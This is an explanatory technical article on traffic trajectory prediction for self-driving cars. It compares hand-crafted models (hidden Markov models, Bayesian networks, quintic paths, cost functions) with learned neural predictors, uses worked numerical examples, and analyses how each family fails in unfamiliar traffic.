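# Hand-crafted and learned interaction models for predicting traffic around self-driving cars, and how each fails in unfamiliar traffic

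## The prediction task and what counts as unfamiliar traffic

Trajectory prediction is the part of automated driving that forecasts where other road users will be over the next few seconds. A self-driving car, called the ego vehicle, needs these forecasts to plan because nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians will have moved by the time it reaches a stretch of road. It predicts the path of each of these agents from the agent's recent movement and surroundings. The agents also respond to one another. When a driver brakes for a slow truck, the driver behind has to brake too, or change lanes and make a third driver give way. The interaction model is the part of a predictor that represents such effects. Engineers have written some interaction models by hand and have trained others, now mostly neural networks, on recorded traffic. Both kinds can fail in traffic that differs from what the engineers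 anticipated or what the recordings contain.

### The task

*Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (Yao, 2026) describes a modular design in which perception software turns sensor readings into a list of agents and a map, and prediction software uses these to predict the agents' future motions. The planner, which chooses the ego vehicle's path, uses those predictions to rule out paths that could end in a collision (Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025, *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving*). If the predictor misses a cut-in, the ego vehicle can end up too fast and too close, and a false alarm makes it brake unnecessarily. Some newer systems train a single network to go from sensor readings to a planned path, but according to Yao, the competitive ones typically keep prediction as an explicit step. A known flaw of predicting first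 and planning second is that the ego vehicle's own path changes what other agents do, and a system that ignores this tends to drive too cautiously.

Deo and Trivedi (2018) define the task for freeways in *Convolutional Social Pooling for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction*. The input **X** contains 3 seconds of past positions for the vehicle being predicted and for every vehicle within 90 feet (27 m) ahead of it or behind it, in its own lane and the lanes on either side. **Y** is the predicted vehicle's positions over the next 5 seconds. The predictor estimates P(**Y** | **X**), a probability distribution over future paths given the past ones. One reason it estimates a distribution is that **X** doesn't include the driver's destination or temperament.

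Suppose a car on a freeway is travelling at 30 m/s in the middle lane, 40 m behind a truck travelling at 20 m/s. The simplest forecast assumes that the car's velocity stays constant. If the driver instead brakes evenly at 2.5 m/s² for 4 seconds and settles in behind the truck, the forecast is wrong by ½ × 2.5 × t² metres after t seconds of braking. The error is 1.25 m after one second, 5 m after two and 20 m after four. After five seconds, the forecast places the car inside the truck, 10 m past its rear bumper.

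Real traffic is easier to predict on average. Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, note that vehicles commonly drive straight at a constant speed. On recorded freeway traffic, Deo and Trivedi measured a typical constant-velocity error of 0.73 m at one second, 1.78 m at two and 6.68 m at five, which is well over a car's length. Such averages mix many uneventful seconds with a few in which a driver brakes or changes lanes, and safety depends mostly on those few.

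The driver behind the truck might also overtake on the left or the right. All three futures fit the same three seconds of past movement. Neighboring cars help distinguish them, since a car alongside in the left lane makes a move to the left unlikely, while a gap opening on the right makes a move to the right more likely. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) adopts a definition under which two road users interact when their behavior can be interpreted as influenced by the possibility that both intend to occupy the same space at the same time in the near future. Traffic law settles few of these encounters. Wang and colleagues observe that it forbids collisions but does not specify who should make room for whom in a congested lane.

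Information about neighbors measurably improves prediction. When Ettinger and colleagues gave a basic neural network one new input, a representation of how the agents in the scene relate to each other, its average error for vehicles over 8 seconds fell from 2.63 m to 1.67 m, counting only the best of six guesses.

### Measuring the error

Four measures recur in tests of predictors. Below, ŷ is a predicted position and y the true one.

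- RMSE, the root mean squared error, is √(mean of ‖ŷ − y‖²) over all test cases at a given time ahead, in meters. Squaring gives large misses extra weight.
- NLL, the negative log-likelihood, is −log P(**Y** | **X**) for the path that the agent really took. It is low when the predictor gave high probability to what happened, and it has no physical unit.
- minADE applies when a predictor offers several paths, commonly six. For each path one averages ‖ŷ − y‖ over all future time steps, and minADE is the lowest of these averages.
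- minFDE is the same for the final time step only.

Many tests also use a miss rate, the share of cases in which none of the predicted paths comes close enough to the one actually taken. Argoverse 2, one of the public datasets described below, uses a limit of 2 m.

RMSE can give a better score to a prediction that is certain to be wrong than to one that is right half the time. Deo and Trivedi illustrate this defect with an overtaking driver. Suppose the driver is behind a truck, is certain to overtake, and is equally likely to do so on either side, with lanes 3.7 m wide. If we count only the sideways error once the lane change is complete, a predictor that chooses the left lane is exactly right half the time and 7.4 m wrong the other half, so its RMSE is √(½ × 7.4²), or 5.2 m. A predictor that chooses the middle lane, where the car will certainly not be, is 3.7 m wrong every time, so its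 RMSE is only 3.7 m.

NLL reverses the ranking. A distribution made of two equally weighted bell curves, one over each outer lane with a spread of 0.5 m, gets an NLL of about 0.9. The lowest NLL a single bell curve over the middle lane can get is 2.7, and only if it is wide enough to cover all three lanes.

A predictor that offers one path to the left and one to the right also does well on minADE. But Ettinger and colleagues found that minADE improves artificially as a predictor offers more guesses, because the measure ignores the probability the predictor gave each one. A path with a probability of 1 percent counts as much as one with 90 percent, yet the planner must decide which of the six paths to take seriously. In their usual form, all four measures also score each agent separately. Yao points out that two forecasts can therefore each look accurate even when together they show two cars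 colliding.

### Kinds of predictor

*A survey on motion prediction and risk assessment for intelligent vehicles* (Lefèvre, Vasquez and Laugier, 2014) uses an older classification that sorts predictors by what they assume about the agents. Physics-based models use only the laws of motion. A simple one predicts that the car behind the truck will keep its present speed and heading. Lefèvre and colleagues consider physics-based models useful only for predicting less than a second ahead, because they cannot anticipate a maneuver or a reaction to the vehicle in front.

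Maneuver-based models first estimate what the driver intends from cues such as speed, position and turn signal, then predict a path that carries it out. They can predict further ahead, but they treat each vehicle as if it were alone on the road, so they could forecast a move to the left even when another car is already there. Interaction-aware models also account for how vehicles' movements depend on one another. In 2014 there were few such models, and most were dynamic Bayesian networks (graphs of variables with probabilities attached, repeated at successive time steps). They were hard to run in real time because computing every vehicle's possible paths took so much computation.

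The three levels don't specify whether an interaction model is hand-crafted or learned. A hand-crafted model is a predictor whose structure, categories or cost functions engineers wrote, even if they fitted some of its numbers to data. A learned model is a neural network that infers from recorded traffic how road users affect each other. Some models fall between these two, such as the hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state, such as the stage of a lane change, evolves step by step and makes some observations more likely than others. Engineers can fit its probabilities to recordings, as Lefèvre and colleagues describe, but people choose which maneuvers it includes. *Large Foundation Models for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, describes the older machine-learning methods as data-driven with predefined driving intentions.

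Learned models also have hand-crafted parts. Deo and Trivedi trained an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a running summary, to learn the influence of neighboring vehicles from data. But it predicts paths for six maneuver classes that they defined by hand. For example, "braking" means an average speed over the next 5 seconds below 0.8 times the present speed. According to Abdel Madjid and colleagues, the trucking company Aurora combines learned prediction with constraints taken from driving rules. Learned models now have the best accuracy scores, so in practice the question is often which parts of a mostly learned system are hand-crafted, and whether a given failure comes from those parts or from the training data.

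### The recorded traffic

Most of the published tests use a handful of public datasets, four of which come up repeatedly.

- NGSIM, a US government program, recorded two freeways and two city streets. The Federal Highway Administration's *US Highway 101 Dataset* (2007) covers 640 m of one Los Angeles freeway for 45 minutes of a June morning in 2005, with every vehicle's position each tenth of a second.
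- Argoverse 2, which Wilson, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Argoverse 2*, introduced, has 250,000 scenes from six US cities, each with 5 seconds of history and 6 to forecast.
- The Waymo Open Motion Dataset, from the robotaxi company Waymo, has 103,354 segments of 20 seconds from six US cities, 574 hours in all. The standard task is to forecast 8 seconds from about one second of history.
- nuScenes, by Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019), in *nuScenes*, has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds from Boston and Singapore, labeled twice a second, and so includes both right-hand and left-hand traffic.

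Argoverse 2 and the Waymo dataset consist of recordings selected for interesting encounters, so they contain more merging, turning and crossing than an ordinary hour of driving. This makes them harder tests than NGSIM, but it also means their error rates cannot be converted into errors per mile.

### Three kinds of unfamiliar traffic

Unfamiliar traffic is traffic that differs from what a model's designers planned for or from what its training data contained. It comes in three kinds, which require different abilities.

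A new arrangement combines familiar maneuvers in an unfamiliar way. The recordings used to develop a model may include many lane changes and many slow trucks, but no lane change with a truck ahead, a motorcycle alongside and a gap two cars back. The number of possible combinations grows so fast with the number of vehicles that no recording contains them all.

A new place brings different roads, rules or habits. *CAMNet* (2025) notes that Argoverse 2 was recorded only in the United States, where roundabouts are less common than in European cities. Traffic can also differ widely within one country. Wilson and colleagues report that motorcycles and mopeds are 15 times as frequent in Miami as in Detroit in winter. But datasets also differ in their sensors and processing, and Yao warns that such artifacts can degrade a model's performance. When a model does worse on another city's recordings,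 the equipment may therefore be part of the cause, along with the traffic.

The remaining kind is a behavior or agent that nobody planned for, such as a driver going the wrong way or a loose horse. Milder cases are common. Abdel Madjid and colleagues list drivers who change lanes across a solid line, turn from the wrong lane or run a red light. Researchers can imitate unforeseen behavior by leaving some cases out of the training data. *Forecasting the Past* (2026) removed left turns, right turns and very fast driving from a training set and then tested on them. This creates a known and repeatable gap, though a left turn is much less unusual than something truly unforeseen.

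The same scene can be familiar to one model and unfamiliar to another. A U-turn is familiar to a network trained on many of them, but a hidden Markov model without a U-turn class cannot classify it correctly. A cost function is a formula that scores possible movements, with the lowest-scoring one taken as the forecast. It can score even an arrangement of cars that appears in no recording. Unfamiliar scenes can also be simple. *ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) withheld unusual road layouts from training, and one of its examples is a fast, straight road with few crossings.

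Researchers call a test in-distribution when its data resemble the training data, and out-of-distribution when the data differ in some stated way. That difference varies from study to study, and Navarro and colleagues complain that results are hard to compare because each method comes with its own choice of what to vary. A good score on one kind of unfamiliar traffic is weak evidence about performance on the others.

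### The claim under test

Deo and Trivedi wrote that models with hand-crafted cost functions "do not depend on training data and can generalize to new traffic configurations", but that the quality of the design limits them. Learned models avoid that limit, but they need a large dataset to generalize because traffic configurations vary so much. Deo and Trivedi chose the learned approach, partly because large freeway datasets had become available. They meant the NGSIM data from two freeways, which covers 90 minutes of traffic in total.

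The claim sounds plausible, but it appears in their review of earlier work without an experiment to support it. Their paper does compare a cost-function model with the new networks, but only on held-out vehicles from the same freeway recordings, where nothing about the road or the drivers is new. The claim also covers only new arrangements, not how either family of models behaves in a city with different habits or when an agent does something that neither the designers nor the recordings included.

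Evidence on these questions comes from the structure of the models, accuracy tests on the roads where their data was collected and on other roads, and experiments that alter recorded scenes. More direct evidence about road safety comes from simulations in which the car acts on its predictions, crash and recall records of deployed vehicles, and trials of warning signals and combined models.

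## Hidden Markov models and Bayesian networks: what their structure implies

Hidden Markov models and Bayesian networks both treat a driver's intention as a hidden variable and compute its probability from observations such as position and speed. Engineers list the possible intentions and usually fit the model's other parameters to recorded traffic. The model can fail when the driver's maneuver is not on the list, when the parameters were fitted to too few examples, or when the model leaves out whatever the driver is reacting to.

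### Recognizing maneuvers with hidden Markov models

*How would surround vehicles move?* (Deo, Rangesh and Trivedi, 2018) sorts freeway traffic into ten maneuver classes, defined relative to the ego vehicle. Four are lane passes, in which a vehicle in another lane moves ahead of the ego vehicle or falls behind it, on the left or the right. In the two overtake classes, a vehicle starts behind the ego vehicle in the same lane, pulls out to one side and passes. In the two cut-in classes, a vehicle passes the ego vehicle and then enters its lane in front of it. The last two classes cover vehicles that drift into the ego vehicle's lane, either ahead of it or behind it.

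Each class has its own hidden Markov model (HMM), which describes the maneuver as a series of hidden stages. The stages of a left overtake might correspond to closing in, pulling out and passing, although the training does not name them. At each time step the vehicle either stays in its present stage or moves on to the next, and it never goes back, which is why engineers call this a left-to-right HMM. Each stage has a probability distribution, built from several bell curves, over four measurements: the vehicle's position along and across the road, and its speed in both directions. The likelihood of an observed track o₁ … o_T under class k adds up every sequence of stages s₁ … s_T that could have produced it:

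P(o₁ … o_T | k) = Σ P(s₁) P(o₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) P(o₂ | s₂) × … × P(s_T | s_T₋₁) P(o_T | s_T)

The model can fit both slow and quick overtakes because the probabilities of moving between stages allow for differences in timing. The distributions within the stages let it fit different paths too.

Deo and colleagues fitted these numbers with the Baum-Welch algorithm. It starts from rough values, computes how probable each stage is at each moment of the training tracks, re-estimates the values using those probabilities as weights, and repeats. The training tracks were overlapping 3-second snippets, because on the road a car may first come into view halfway through its maneuver. To classify a new snippet, the program computes its log-likelihood under all ten HMMs and picks the class with the highest. A second statistical model, fitted only to recorded paths of that class, then forecasts the next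 5 seconds, and the program averages this forecast with one based on the laws of motion.

Laugier and colleagues had combined the two steps in a similar way in 2011. According to Deo and colleagues, that system used a hierarchical HMM to choose among four maneuvers and a separate Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole curves, to forecast the path for each. Laugier and colleagues tested the classification on real highway data but the forecasts only on simulated data, as part of estimating collision risk.

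The ten HMMs process one vehicle at a time. Deo and colleagues add interaction afterwards, with an energy function that selects a compatible set of maneuvers for all the vehicles in the scene.

### Accuracy on rare maneuvers

The HMMs classified 83.49% of the test snippets correctly, but only 55.89% of the overtakes and cut-ins, which Deo and colleagues single out as rare and critical for safety. If the test snippets were divided among the classes as in the full dataset, accuracy on the other maneuvers was about 89%. The energy function raised overall accuracy to 84.24%, and helped more in stop-and-go traffic, where accuracy rose from 84.84% to 87.19%.

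This may be because some maneuvers were rarely recorded. Of 363 tracks, 292 were lane passes, while only 8 were left overtakes and 8 were left cut-ins. Deo and colleagues cut the left overtakes into 1,629 training snippets, but about 200 came from each overtake and overlapped heavily, so they still represented only eight pieces of driving. They also mirrored every track, which turned the 17 right overtakes into additional left ones, and shifted tracks forward and back by up to 6 m, but neither step added drivers who behaved differently.

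Dividing the traffic into classes improved the forecasts even though 44% of the labels were wrong. For overtakes and cut-ins, the average error after 5 seconds was 2.49 m with separate classes, 2.68 m with a single statistical model for all traffic, and 2.90 m with the laws of motion alone. Some wrong labels may have done little harm, since a left overtake and a left lane pass can look similar for a few seconds.

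These HMMs also depend on the roads where the recordings were made. Vehicles' positions across the road implicitly reflect the lane layout, and Deo and colleagues avoided shifting tracks sideways to preserve it. On a road with narrower lanes, the fitted positions would no longer match the lanes. Deo and Trivedi's remark that hand-crafted cost functions do not depend on training data therefore doesn't apply to all hand-crafted models. Engineers chose the classes and left-to-right structure of these HMMs, but everything that distinguishes one class from another was learned from about 45 minutes of Californian freeway driving.

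### Causes and signs in a Bayesian network

An HMM of this kind uses only signs that a maneuver is under way. A Bayesian network can also use the reasons for it, because the probability of each variable in its graph depends on the variables that influence it. For maneuvers, engineers distinguish causal evidence, such as a slow truck ahead or a free lane on the left, from diagnostic evidence, such as a turn signal or a sideways movement. If M is the maneuver, C the causal evidence and D the diagnostic evidence, and if the signs depend on the causes only through the maneuver, then

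P(M | C, D) ∝ P(M | C) × P(D | M)

Suppose a driver changes lanes in 10% of ordinary moments but in 30% of moments behind a slow truck with a free lane alongside. Suppose also that the turn signal is on in 70% of lane changes and 2% of the time otherwise. Seeing the signal then raises the probability of a lane change to 80% in ordinary moments and to 94% behind the truck. An engineer can reason about each of these numbers separately, and can estimate the effects of the truck and the signal from different recordings.

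Schreier, Willert and Adamy applied this approach to driver assistance in *Bayesian, maneuver-based, long-term trajectory prediction and criticality assessment for driver assistance systems* (2014) and again in *An Integrated Approach to Maneuver-Based Trajectory Prediction and Criticality Assessment* (2016). Their network assigns a probability to each of six maneuver classes. Each class has its own motion model, which forecasts a spread of future positions rather than a single path, because drivers carry out the same maneuver differently. The system randomly samples many futures from these forecasts to estimate how soon the probability of a collision becomes critical. Because the output includes several possible maneuvers, a planner can allow for a lane change with a probability of only 20%.

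### Interaction at intersections

When a car slows as it approaches an intersection, its driver may be about to turn or may be braking for the car in front. A dynamic Bayesian network, which links the variables at one time step to those at the next, can represent both explanations.

*Interaction-Aware Probabilistic Behavior Prediction in Urban Environments* (Schulz, Hubmann and colleagues, 2018) describes a Bayesian network for intersections without traffic lights. Each driver in the network has a route, an intended order of passing relative to other cars, and an action (an acceleration and a rate of turning). The program reads the possible routes from a digital map, so it lists more routes for a roundabout with more exits. Where two routes overlap, a driver without right of way may intend to go before the other car or after it.

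The action depends on the driver's own intentions and on where everyone is now. It does not depend directly on what the other drivers intend. Interaction still builds up over time, because each action changes the positions to which the others respond at the next step. Behind another car, the highest acceleration that the model considers reasonable is

a = a₀ [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

where v is the driver's speed, v₀ the speed limit, s the gap to the car ahead, s* the gap that the driver would want at that speed and closing rate, and a₀ a comfortable acceleration. With the settings that Schulz and colleagues used, a car doing 12 m/s on a clear road with a 50 km/h limit can speed up by 0.3 m/s². If there is a car 30 m ahead doing 8 m/s, the same formula calls for braking at about 1.2 m/s². The braking then needs no turn to explain it.

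To infer the intentions, the program keeps 1,000 guesses, called particles, each describing the whole scene. It moves every particle forward one step, compares it with the new measurement and gives more weight to those that match. The probability of a route is the share of the total weight held by particles with that route.

Schulz and colleagues compared this model with one that used the same map but ignored other cars. In a simulated scene, a driver who wanted to turn left waited for a car with right of way. The full model gave a right turn a low probability because the way to the right was free, so a driver turning right would not have waited. Once the waiting car moved off, the model correctly gave the left turn the highest probability. The map-only model gave the right turn a higher probability as the car slowed, because the right turn had the tightest curve and so required the lowest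 speed. When the car became too slow even for a right turn, no route could explain its speed, and the probabilities fluctuated at random. The same thing happened in a real recording, where a car slowed down behind another that had to give way.

The full model can fail in the same way when the engineers leave out an option. In a variant of the simulated scene, the driver turned left ahead of the other car instead of waiting. A version of the model built on the assumption that the driver would give way also predicted a right turn, because under that assumption the car would keep moving only if it turned right. When the model included both passing orders, it predicted the left turn correctly.

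Across five real scenes with 15 vehicles, the full model had the lowest error, but it was only slightly better than the map-only model because no vehicles were interacting in most time steps. These results are weak evidence of how often the full model would help on the road, but the individual scenes show clearly why it helps.

The model by Schulz and colleagues also has fixed limits. It excludes lane changes and overtaking, and it assumes, as their data suggested, that approaching cars do not influence a driver who has right of way. That assumption would probably be less accurate in a city where drivers routinely push in and others brake for them. The number of route combinations also grows exponentially with the number of cars. If each car has three possible routes, three cars have 27 combinations and ten have 59,049. With three cars, computing one 0.2-second time step took about 0.3 seconds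 in unoptimized code.

Liebner's doctoral thesis from Karlsruhe, *Fahrerabsichtserkennung und Risikobewertung für warnende Fahrerassistenzsysteme* (2016), used dynamic Bayesian networks for a system that warns drivers. The system has to look 2 to 3 seconds ahead because drivers need time to react. It uses parametric driver models, which are formulas with a few adjustable numbers, such as the driver's desired speed and following distance. At every time step, the system assembles a new network from these models to match the current road and road users. Liebner regards this as the method's main advantage because it lets the method be applied to arbitrary traffic situations. This flexibility does address new arrangements of familiar behavior, but not a driver who does something that none of the formulas describe.

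### A maneuver missing from the list

If a model has only two classes, keeping the lane and changing lanes, and a driver begins a U-turn, the car's track fits neither class well. It fits a lane change somewhat better because the car is moving sideways.

| Class | Prior | Likelihood of the track | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep lane | 0.9 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.009 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.9% |
| Change lane | 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ | 1.000 × 10⁻⁷ | 99.1% |

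The model labels the U-turn a lane change with 99% confidence. Its last step divides each product by the sum of the products, 1.009 × 10⁻⁷, so that the probabilities of the listed classes add up to one. The 99% therefore means only that a lane change fits the track much better than keeping the lane does. Both fit it very poorly, but the division removes that information. A planner that uses the label will prepare for the car to settle into the next lane, when the car is about to cross the road.

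Engineers could have the program check the sum before dividing and raise an alarm when it is very small. But the size of a likelihood also depends on the units, the number of measurements and the length of the track, so they would need a separate threshold for each model.

The ten HMMs of Deo and colleagues also form a closed set. They don't use priors or divide by a total, but one of the ten always has the highest log-likelihood, however low it is. The particle method of Schulz and colleagues divides by the total weight of the particles, so the map-only model kept producing route probabilities after every route had stopped fitting.

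This failure differs from the poor result on overtakes and cut-ins. The HMMs had a correct class for each of those maneuvers but often failed to choose it, most likely because their parameters were fitted to so few examples. More recordings of overtakes would probably help, but more recordings of U-turns would help only if someone also added a class for them. If annotators labeled U-turns as lane changes, the lane-change class would become broader and its forecasts vaguer.

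The 83.49% figure also doesn't measure how often the list was inadequate, because annotators gave every test track one of the same ten labels, so "none of these" was never the right answer. The waiting car in the simulated intersection illustrates a different problem. The left turn was on the map-only model's list, but the model had no way to represent the other car, and neither a longer list nor more data would have fixed that.

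### The catch-all class

The usual remedy is to add a catch-all class for maneuvers that fit none of the named classes. If the priors in the example are 0.89 for keeping the lane, 0.10 for changing lanes and 0.01 for the catch-all class, and the U-turn has a likelihood of 10⁻³ under the catch-all class, the products of prior and likelihood become 8.9 × 10⁻¹⁰, 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵. The probability of the catch-all class is then 99%, and that of a lane change falls to 1%.

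The lane-change class concentrates nearly all of its probability on a narrow band of paths and leaves almost none for a U-turn. A catch-all class spreads its probability thinly over every path, so it can be the more probable class when a car makes a U-turn. If an ordinary lane change has a likelihood of 0.1 under the lane-change class, the model still gives that class a probability of 99.9%.

The engineers have to choose how thinly to spread the catch-all class's probability. A clumsy lane change with a likelihood of 10⁻⁴ under its own class would get 50% for each of the two classes. If the engineers lowered the catch-all likelihood to 10⁻⁶ to avoid this, the U-turn would again be classified as a lane change, with 90% confidence. Recordings are only of limited help in choosing the value, because the class exists for behavior they rarely or never contain.

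Schreier (2016), in *Bayesian Environment Representation, Prediction, and Criticality Assessment for Driver Assistance Systems*, argues that a catch-all class lets the same system detect irrational driving and work both on well-marked roads and in places without clear lanes. Simulations for the thesis suggested that the complete system can suppress false warnings and still give true ones in time, but they did not measure the catch-all class's contribution separately.

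Liebner takes a more limited approach, in which the driver models include a probability that the observed acceleration is unrelated to the model, and a similar probability for the driver's head movements. In general, a term like this stops a single odd measurement from ruling out the correct intention, but it does not add new intentions to the model.

In *Interaction-aware Prediction of Urban Traffic Scenarios*, Philipp and Goehring used an HMM with a catch-all class in a test car in Berlin. The other classes are turning left or right, changing lanes left or right, and keeping the lane. The HMM updates the class probabilities ten times a second from the vehicle's motion, its turn signal and how much the driver would gain by changing lanes. The catch-all covers U-turns, pulling into a parking lot and running a red light, and it is the only class for pedestrians and anything moving off the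 road. A high probability for the catch-all doesn't necessarily mean danger, so the planner needs other information to distinguish a driver running a red light from one who is parking.

Behavior this varied does not allow a precise forecast. Philipp and Goehring assume that the agent keeps its current velocity and ignore the map, the traffic rules and any obstacles. They consider such forecasts good for 1 to 3 seconds, which should leave time for an emergency reaction. That is reasonable for a driver who runs a red light at a steady speed, but too optimistic for a U-turn. A car that starts one at 5 m/s on a circle with a radius of 6 m is 2 m away from the constant-velocity forecast after one second and almost 16 m away after three. The system could allow for a wider range of positions, but the ego vehicle would then have to keep clear of much more of the road.

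An HMM can predict a maneuver much better when it has a class for it, as a test drive by Philipp and Goehring shows. The predicted car made a U-turn, which the HMM could treat as a left turn because the map contained a lane for it. The turn became the most probable maneuver while the car was still about 25 m from the turning lane and had not moved sideways, because the car was slowing down with nothing in front of it and only the turn explained that. From then on, the full system's error stayed very low for the whole 10-second forecast, while the error of the methods that predicted driving straight on rose to almost 100 m.

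The full system did worse earlier in the same drive. The car was traveling at 12 m/s where 14 m/s was allowed. Because the model assumes that drivers go as fast as the rules and comfort permit, it wrongly predicted that the car would accelerate. Over 10 seconds, its position error grew larger than that of a constant-velocity forecast. The model also can't predict swerving. When an obstacle blocks a lane, it always predicts a full stop or a lane change. A driver can also depart from the engineers' assumptions in these ways, even during a maneuver the model includes.

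The successful forecast also depended on the map. If a driver made the same U-turn where the map showed no turning lane, the HMM's possible maneuvers would not include a turn, and the best available forecast would be that the car continues straight.

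## Polynomial paths and cost functions: what their structure implies

Once a predictor has recognized a lane change, it still has to predict the car's path and check whether other vehicles leave room for it. Engineers have used polynomials for the path and cost functions for the check. Both are formulas that give an answer for any arrangement of cars, even one that nobody has recorded. But the polynomial requires an assumption about where the maneuver will end, and the cost function requires one about what drivers try to avoid.

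### From a maneuver to a path

*Vehicle Trajectory Prediction based on Motion Model and Maneuver Recognition* (Houenou, Bonnifait and colleagues, 2013) fits a polynomial to a recognized maneuver. The program compares the vehicle's recent path with the lane center lines and selects a maneuver from a fixed list, such as keeping the lane or changing lanes.

The selected maneuver determines where the path ends. A lane change ends on the center line of the new lane, with no remaining sideways speed or sideways acceleration. Sensors supply the same three quantities for the start of the path: the car's present sideways position, speed and acceleration. That makes six conditions, and a polynomial of degree five, called a quintic, has six coefficients:

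d(t) = c₀ + c₁t + c₂t² + c₃t³ + c₄t⁴ + c₅t⁵

Here d is the car's sideways distance from the center of its original lane. The starting conditions give c₀, c₁ and c₂ directly, and the end conditions give three linear equations for the rest. For a car that starts in the center of its lane, driving straight ahead, and moves over by a distance D in a time T, the solution is

d = D(10τ³ − 15τ⁴ + 6τ⁵), with τ = t/T

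If the lanes are 3.5 m apart and the change takes 5 seconds, the car has moved 0.20 m sideways after one second, 1.11 m after two and 1.75 m at the halfway point.

Because the maneuver does not determine how long the lane change takes, Houenou and colleagues compare paths of different durations. They choose the one that minimizes the peak normal acceleration (at right angles to the direction of travel) plus the duration multiplied by a weight w. On a straight road, the peak for the path above is about 5.8 × D/T², or 0.81 m/s² for a 5-second change. Shortening the change raises this peak but reduces the time penalty, and the sum is lowest at T = (11.5 D/w)^⅓. A weight of 0.32 gives a duration of 5 seconds, and doubling the weight shortens it to 4 seconds.

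This choice of duration is already a small cost function, with the same weight for every driver. If a driver in a hurry takes 3 seconds to change lanes when the formula gives 5, the car has moved 2.77 m sideways after two seconds, while the forecast puts it at 1.11 m, still mostly in its old lane.

The last step combines the polynomial with a motion model that assumes a constant yaw rate and acceleration, meaning that the car keeps turning and changing speed exactly as it is now. The motion model is more accurate over short times and the polynomial over longer ones, so the combined forecast shifts gradually from the motion model to the polynomial. In the 5-second lane change, for example, a car traveling at 30 m/s is close to its peak sideways acceleration after one second. The motion model's forecast from that moment is only 3 cm wrong a second later. But it assumes the car is still curving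 to the left when the driver has begun to straighten out, so four seconds after the forecast it puts the car 8.8 m to the side of its original lane center, when the true distance is 3.5 m.

### When the end point is wrong

Houenou and colleagues tested the method on recordings of real driving. The program recognized maneuvers with a high success rate, and combining the two forecasts improved accuracy. But lane changes are hard to recognize early. On the 5-second path above, a car has moved only 20 cm sideways after one second, and drivers can drift that far without leaving their lane.

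Houenou and colleagues exclude U-turns, very low speeds and obstacles. Excluding obstacles matters most for interaction, because other cars are obstacles. The quintic path ends in the center of the next lane whether or not a truck is there, so the method has no interaction model.

A driver can also abandon a lane change. Suppose the driver in the example has moved 1.11 m across after two seconds, notices a motorcycle alongside, and is back in the center of the original lane after five seconds. The forecast made at the start puts the car in the center of the next lane at five seconds, an error of one lane width, or 3.5 m. The program can correct the forecast as new measurements arrive, but only after the recognition step has reclassified the maneuver from changing lanes to keeping the lane. At two seconds the car is still moving left at 1.2 m/s, and nothing in its motion yet indicates that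 the driver will turn back.

A quintic can describe the abandoned lane change quite well, so the failure does not come from using such a simple curve. The quintic d = 32τ³(1 − τ)² moves out by 1.1 m and returns to the lane center after 5 seconds. The program would not produce this curve at the start because it had assumed a different end point.

Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2022), in *An Empirical Bayes Analysis of Object Trajectory Representation Models*, found that the choice of curve matters little. They divided the gap between a forecast and a recorded position into three parts: noise in the recording, error because no curve of the chosen form can follow the true path, and error because the predictor picks the wrong curve. They estimated the first two together by fitting polynomials to complete tracks of vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians in three large datasets, including 1.84 million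 vehicle tracks from Waymo's dataset. They also estimated the sensor noise, which the datasets do not state, to keep the polynomials from fitting it.

Polynomials of moderate degree fitted the tracks closely, with an error that was small compared with the total error of the best predictors of the time. This is physically plausible because vehicles have mass and drivers prefer smooth motion. Fitting a completed track is much easier than forecasting one, and Yao and colleagues deliberately did not test any predictor. But their result shows that the weakness of the 2013 method was its assumed maneuver and end point. Yao came to the same view of polynomials in 2026, when some neural networks were already using them as an input and output format.

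### A cost for the whole scene

A cost function can supply the missing interaction by scoring the predicted paths of all the vehicles together. Deo and colleagues did this in the freeway system with ten HMMs. For each vehicle, the HMMs supply a short list of the most likely maneuvers, and a statistical model supplies a path for each. The program then picks one maneuver per vehicle so as to minimize the energy

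E = Σᵢ (−log Lᵢ + λ/dᵢ) + λ Σᵢⱼ 1/dᵢⱼ

Lᵢ is the likelihood of vehicle i's observed track under a given maneuver, so −log Lᵢ is low when the HMM fits well. The distance dᵢ is the closest that the vehicle's predicted path comes to the ego vehicle in the next 5 seconds, and dᵢⱼ is the closest that vehicles i and j come to each other. The last sum runs over pairs of vehicles. The weight λ sets how much a near miss counts relative to a good fit. Deo and colleagues chose λ by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that worked best on recordings left out of the fitting. Their printed formula counts each pair of other vehicles twice, which gives it twice the weight of a pair that includes the ego vehicle.

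Eight vehicles with three candidate maneuvers each have 6,561 possible combinations. To find the cheapest one, Deo and colleagues use integer linear programming, a standard method for choosing among yes-or-no options whose costs simply add up. The distance between two vehicles does not fit this form at first, because it depends on two choices at once. The program therefore represents each option by a variable y that is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and introduces another such variable z for each pair of options, with the conditions

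z ≤ y₁, z ≤ y₂ and z ≥ y₁ + y₂ − 1

Together these make z equal to 1 exactly when both options are chosen, so the cost of the pair can be attached to z. The extra step raised the average computing time from 0.09 to 0.15 seconds per frame, still fast enough for about six predictions a second.

Deo and colleagues selected three scenes in which the energy function changed the HMMs' prediction. In one, the HMMs had classified a car as overtaking the ego vehicle on the right, but three other cars occupied the right lane. Every path through that lane came close to one of them, so the program correctly predicted instead that the car would stay behind the ego vehicle. In another, the HMMs rated an overtake on the left as slightly more likely than one on the right. Cars in the left lane raised the energy of the left overtake, and the program correctly changed the prediction to the right. In the last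 scene, two vehicles blocked a car that the HMMs had classified as driving straight past, and the program predicted that it would cut in front of the ego vehicle to get around one of them.

The effect was modest over the whole test. The number of misclassified maneuvers fell by about 4.5% overall, and by about 17% in stop-and-go traffic, where cars constrain each other more. The average position error after 5 seconds fell by only 2 cm overall, from 2.20 m to 2.18 m, and by 4 cm in stop-and-go traffic. The stop-and-go figures come from a single recording of about three minutes, so they are weak evidence of how much the method would help in other dense traffic.

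### How the weight decides the prediction

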